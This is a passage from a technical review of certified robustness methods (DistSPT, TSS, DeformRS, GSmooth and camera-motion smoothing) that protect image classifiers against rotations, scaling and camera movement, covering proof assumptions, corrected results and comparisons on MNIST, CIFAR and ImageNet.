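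The correction also overturned a comparison with DeepG. In the NeurIPS version, Fischer and colleagues wrote that they significantly improved on DeepG's MNIST results, which were 87% for rotations within ±30° and 76.3% for shifts of up to two pixels. In the corrected paper, which no longer makes this claim, DistSPT with a common E certified 85% for the same rotations and 49% for shifts over a distance of only √2 pixels.

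For IndivSPT on rotated MNIST digits, accuracy fell but the certified share rose, from 74% to 81%.

The first implementation of TSS also had a bug, which Adel Bibi of the University of Oxford found. Li and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgment but do not say there what the bug was or how much it changed the results. They also thank Fischer and Vechev for help with the experimental evaluation.

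### Why attacks are a weak check on the code

The stated confidence of 99% or 99.9% accounts for random sampling but not for programming errors. Both methods use a program to bound a distance between images (E for DistSPT, the coverage distance for TSS). If the program returns too small a bound, the theorem no longer applies, but the output still looks like a valid certificate.

Li and colleagues say their certification is valid because certified accuracy never exceeded accuracy under attack in their experiments. This is weak evidence, although a violation would have revealed an error. The faulty DistSPT results would probably have passed a similar check. BaseSPT, which votes over random rotations without any certificate, scored 99% on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet under attack. The NeurIPS figures for DistSPT were lower, at 97%, at most 56% and 23%.

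Testing the distance bound directly is more informative. This involves transforming an image with many random parameters and checking whether any measured distance exceeds the bound. A single such distance would prove the bound wrong, even if the network still classified the image correctly. The test can still miss a violation in a narrow range of angles, and it does not detect errors in counting votes or computing radii. Finding those errors requires checking the code, which both groups have published.

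## What the frameworks of 2022 and after do about resampling

DistSPT uses pixel noise to tolerate the composition error, and TSS avoids the error because its classifier never resamples the image it receives. Later methods handle resampling differently. The one with the highest figures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet proves its result against a weaker attacker.

### Noise on the sampling coordinates

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *DeformRS*, add the random noise before any interpolation takes place. The DeformRS classifier takes a rotation angle φ as an input alongside the image x. It returns the class with the highest average score over the copies

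T(x, φ + β), with β random.

For an untouched image, φ is 0. An attack changes φ to γ, so the classifier averages over T(x, γ + β). The software adds γ and β and then interpolates x once. Composition therefore holds by definition, whatever the interpolation method, and the smoothing theorem needs no bound on interpolation error.

For rotation and scaling, β is uniform between −λ and λ instead of Gaussian, and the radius is λ(pA − pB). An attack by γ shifts the interval of angles, so a share |γ|/(2λ) of the old angles drops out at one end and an equal share of new angles enters at the other. In the worst case, the classifier returns class A at all the angles that drop out and the runner-up at all the new ones, so A's lead shrinks by |γ|/λ. With λ = 54°, a radius of 30° requires a lead of 56 percentage points, and no radius can exceed 54°.

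Another version of DeformRS displaces every pixel independently, so its certificate covers any deformation, including rotations. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel displacements. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60% at a radius of 2 pixels. By this measure, rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 1° amounts to about 7.3 pixels, and enlarging it by 1% to about 4.2. The largest average radius that Alfarra and colleagues plot for CIFAR-10, 14.6 pixels, covers only about 2° of rotation.

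### Images that arrive already rotated

If an attacker rotates x by γ, the classifier receives only the result, x′ = T(x, γ). Without x or γ, it cannot add γ to its own random angles. It can only set φ to 0 and average over the images T(x′, β), which have been resampled twice. The certificate applies to the images T(x, γ + β), which are resampled once, so it does not cover this attacker.

DeformRS's certificate matches the control experiment of Fischer and colleagues, in which the radii held once a single rotation replaced two successive ones. They used different networks and noise, but their experiment shows that radii of this kind can fail when the classifier has to resample an image it receives.

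Scaling has a further mismatch, unrelated to the pixel grid, because DeformRS adds the attack and the noise to the scaling factor, whereas successive scalings multiply. If the attacker multiplies the coordinates by 1.3 and the noise adds 0.3, DeformRS uses a factor of 1.6. A classifier that received the scaled image and scaled it again by 1.3 would produce a combined factor of 1.69. Smoothing over the logarithm of the factor would fix this mismatch but not the resampling error.

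Alfarra and colleagues state that their attacker can change only the parameters of the transformation, and for this reason they call the results of TSS, DistSPT and DeepG "not directly comparable". A longer version of the paper, *DeformRS* (2021), describes this as a more relaxed form of certification that matters for simulators and generative models, where an adversary may control the parameters. A simulator can add the noise to the attacker's angle before it draws the image, so each image needs only one resampling.

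The same version also mentions accidental camera movements as a motivation, but the certificate does not fit this case. A tilted camera produces one finished photograph, and the classifier has to rotate that photograph to collect its scores.

### What DeformRS achieves against the weaker attacker

The table compares DeformRS with TSS. For each range, the DeformRS results come from the network with the best certified accuracy, and the third column gives that network's accuracy without an attack.

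| Transformation and range | Dataset | DeformRS, no attack | DeformRS, certified | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±50° | MNIST | 97.4% | 94.1–95.5%* | 97.4% |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 70.6% |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 40.0% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, ±30% | MNIST | 99.0% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Scaling, ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 58.8% |
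| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 48.2% | 34.0% | 26.4% |

*\* Range between the published results for ±60° and ±45°.*

DeformRS defines the scaling range by the factor that multiplies the coordinates, so a range of ±30% makes the image between 0.77 and 1.43 times its original size.

On CIFAR-10, DeformRS's network can stay accurate because it never has to classify images with pixel noise. To cover images that arrive already rotated, DeformRS could add an inner layer of pixel noise, as DistSPT does. DistSPT certified at most 25% of images for rotations of ±30° on CIFAR-10, 64 points below DeformRS. The composition error probably explains a large part of this gap, but not all of it, because the networks and the noise on the angles also differ.

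The advantage is much smaller on ImageNet. At 0°, DeformRS classifies 40.0% of images correctly, compared with 46.2% for the TSS classifier, which also has to handle pixel noise. The DeformRS network in the table averaged over rotations of up to ±108°, far more than a certificate for ±30° needs. Training may matter too, since Alfarra and colleagues attribute their weak ImageNet results on shifts to suboptimal training. The table omits one ImageNet network for which *DeformRS* lists certificates of up to 180°. Its noise covered only ±90°, and the formula cannot give a radius larger than that, so the row must contain an error.

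Two comparisons in the paper by Alfarra and colleagues need correcting. For rotations of ±30° on MNIST, they report 96.9% for their method and 95.6% for an early draft of TSS. The final version of TSS reached 97.4% for the wider range of ±50°, so their method no longer leads. For ±10° on CIFAR-10, they list 87.8% for DeepG and claim an improvement of 4 points. But 87.8% is the share of correctly classified images that DeepG certified, and its certified accuracy was 62.5%. The difference is therefore about 29 points, although the two results assume different attackers.

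DeformRS is also fast, because it needs one set of random copies for the whole range instead of one for each sampled angle. In a test with 100 CIFAR-10 images that both DeformRS and the draft version of TSS classified correctly, DeformRS took 12.4 seconds for rotation and 12.2 for scaling, while TSS took 462 and 943. Li and colleagues' final figures for TSS on their own machine are much lower, at 141 seconds for ±30° rotations and 42 for scaling.

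### A trained network in place of the transformation

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, replace the transformation in the classifier's vote with a neural network trained to imitate it. They wanted to certify blurs and other corruptions that have no simple formula, but they also tested rotation and scaling. Their surrogate network encodes the parameter β and the image x separately, adds the two codes, and decodes the sum into a picture:

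S(β, x) = H(F₁(β) + F₂(x)).

In the practical version, F₁ is linear, so each extra degree of rotation moves the code by the same vector a.

Suppose the classifier receives an image x_γ that has already been rotated by γ. If its code F₂(x_γ) were the code of the original plus γa, the classifier's own random rotation would simply add βa. The sum would be the code for a single rotation by β + γ, and composition would hold exactly. In general, the code of the rotated image moves at a different rate. The mismatch is

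D(γ) = ‖dF₂(x_γ)/dγ − a‖₂.

GSmooth covers this mismatch by adding Gaussian noise to the code. If the noise on the angle has standard deviation σ₁ and the noise on the code has standard deviation σ₂, the radius is

R = (1/2M)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where M is the maximum over γ of √(1/σ₁² + D(γ)²/σ₂²).

If D is 0 everywhere, M equals 1/σ₁ and the formula is the usual one. With σ₁ = 10°, σ₂ = 0.2 and a mismatch of 0.02 per degree, both terms under the root are 0.01, and the radius is 29% smaller than without the mismatch. More noise on the code reduces this loss but also makes the images harder to recognize, the same tradeoff as with DistSPT's pixel noise.

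Up to this point, the proof covers only rotations that the surrogate itself produces. An attacker would use ordinary image software, which gives slightly different pixels. Hao and colleagues prove that if the ℓ2 distance between the real and the imitated image is below a small enough ε, the radius for the real transformation is greater than

R(1 − Kε),

where K depends on the derivatives of the surrogate's layers but not on the classifier. They say that their results include this correction and that the approximation error is negligible in practice. However, they report no value of ε or K for rotation, scaling or any other transformation.

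This omission matters because ε has to hold for every angle in the range. Training reduces the average error on random examples, but the error at some angle can still be large. Measuring the error at many angles would give a useful estimate, but a bound would also need either an argument about the angles in between or an allowance for occasional failures, as in DistSPT.

The maximum M has a similar weakness, because GSmooth finds it by searching over the parameter range, and a search can miss the highest value. Rotation and scaling each have only one parameter, so a fine grid would probably come close to the true maximum. But TSS also bounds how much the distances between images can change between its grid points, and GSmooth has no such bound for M.

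Hao and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

| Transformation and range | Dataset | GSmooth | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±50° | MNIST | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-100 | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| Scaling, ±30% | MNIST | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Scaling, ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Scaling, ±30% | CIFAR-100 | 31.2% | 37.8% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes. Hao and colleagues ran TSS on it themselves. TSS does better in all six rows, and they suggest this is because its Lipschitz bound is more elaborate. They give no results for ImageNet.

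An attack designed for GSmooth reduced its accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 images to 68.4%, so a better proof could raise its certified accuracy by at most 2.8 points. An ordinary network scored 65.4% under attack, so GSmooth's practical advantage for these small rotations is modest.

TSS has the highest certified accuracy of the smoothing methods compared so far against an attacker who submits a rotated or rescaled image. On ImageNet, it reaches 30.4% for rotations of ±30° and 26.4% for scaling by ±30%. DeformRS reports higher figures, but they apply only when the attacker can change nothing except the transformation parameters. This comparison does not include the deterministic verifiers published since 2022.

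### Drawing every view from a 3D scene

A camera that turns or moves closer records a new picture instead of resampling an old one. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to restore composition. The method starts from a coloured point cloud, a dense set of 3D points representing the whole scene. For each camera position, a program projects the points onto the image grid and gives every pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it. After a second movement, the program draws the scene again from the new position, so blur doesn't build up from one view to the next.

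When the camera moves along one axis or rotates around one axis, the parameters of successive movements add exactly, and the smoothing theorem applies to the camera position. When a movement combines a shift and a turn, the parameters add only if all shifts use the same fixed coordinate system.

The paper writes the new view as a function of the old image, but a program cannot compute the new view from that image alone. To collect its votes, the classifier needs either the point cloud and the current camera position, or a robot that can move its camera to each random position. If nothing in the scene changes, moving the camera back restores the original view exactly. A certificate computed at the displaced position can then cover the original position too, which gives an individual guarantee without reconstructing any pixels.

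Hu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated room with 20 different objects, using 1,000 random views for each test image and a confidence of 99%. Two of their camera movements resemble transformations of flat images, because turning the camera around its line of sight rotates the picture and moving it towards the object enlarges it. Certified accuracy was over 80% for turns of up to 7° in either direction and 81.7% for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object.

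These ranges are narrow. The test cameras were 2.8 metres from the centre of the room, so a 10 cm movement changes the object's apparent size by less than 4%. Within that range, though, the proof leaves little room for improvement. For one of the two networks, the worst of 100 sampled positions also gave an accuracy of 81.7%, so no proof could certify more.

The remaining error comes from the difference between the drawn view and a real photograph. The program gives each pixel the colour of a single point, whereas a camera sensor averages the light over the pixel's area. The certificate applies to drawn views, and it extends to photographs only if the classifier classifies both kinds of image the same way.

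### Pixel noise between camera positions

Drawing a thousand views for every decision takes a lot of computation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore return to the design of TSS in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, but replace the sampled rotations with views from evenly spaced camera positions.

The coverage distance is easier to bound here than with bilinear interpolation because a pixel keeps the colour of one scene point until another replaces it, much like in the nearest-neighbour images that VeriVis could enumerate. Hu and colleagues space neighbouring positions no farther apart than the shortest stretch of movement during which any point stays on a pixel. If each point occupies a pixel for one unbroken stretch, every pixel changes at most once between neighbouring positions.

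Let d be the ℓ2 distance between two neighbouring sampled views. In any view between them, each pixel has its value from one of the two. The pixels that have already changed determine the distance to the first view, and the rest determine the distance to the second. The squares of these distances sum to d², so the smaller distance is at most d/√2. The certificate holds if the smallest certified radius among the sampled positions is greater than the largest d/√2 over all neighbouring pairs.

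For example, if neighbouring views are at most 1.0 apart, every view in the range is within 0.71 of a sampled one. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, the base classifier must give the same class to at least 92.2% of the noisy copies at every sampled position. This bound needs no extra images between the sampled ones, whereas TSS has to check additional points to bound how much the image can change.

The spacing is hard to choose because a single point that crosses a pixel quickly sets the limit for all positions. Computing the exact stretch for every point is also laborious, so another version of the method uses a lower limit, the distance a point travels across the pixel divided by its greatest speed across the image. This limit requires finer spacing and therefore more views. It is a Lipschitz bound on the position of a point, while the bound in TSS is on pixel brightness. A third version uses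 only the points visible in a single frame, which a depth camera can supply, but it must assume how close the projections of the unseen points are to those of the visible ones.

Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 80% using only 30% of the drawn frames. The classifier is also easier to use than the earlier one. Computing the certificate requires the point cloud, but afterwards the classifier only adds noise to the image it receives, without resampling it or requiring the camera's position.

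Both camera methods rely on random sampling, so a small share of their certificates may be wrong. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a workshop paper, argues that false certificates are unacceptable in safety-critical uses. It proposes a deterministic method that divides the range of camera movements into many small pieces and verifies the network itself on each piece.
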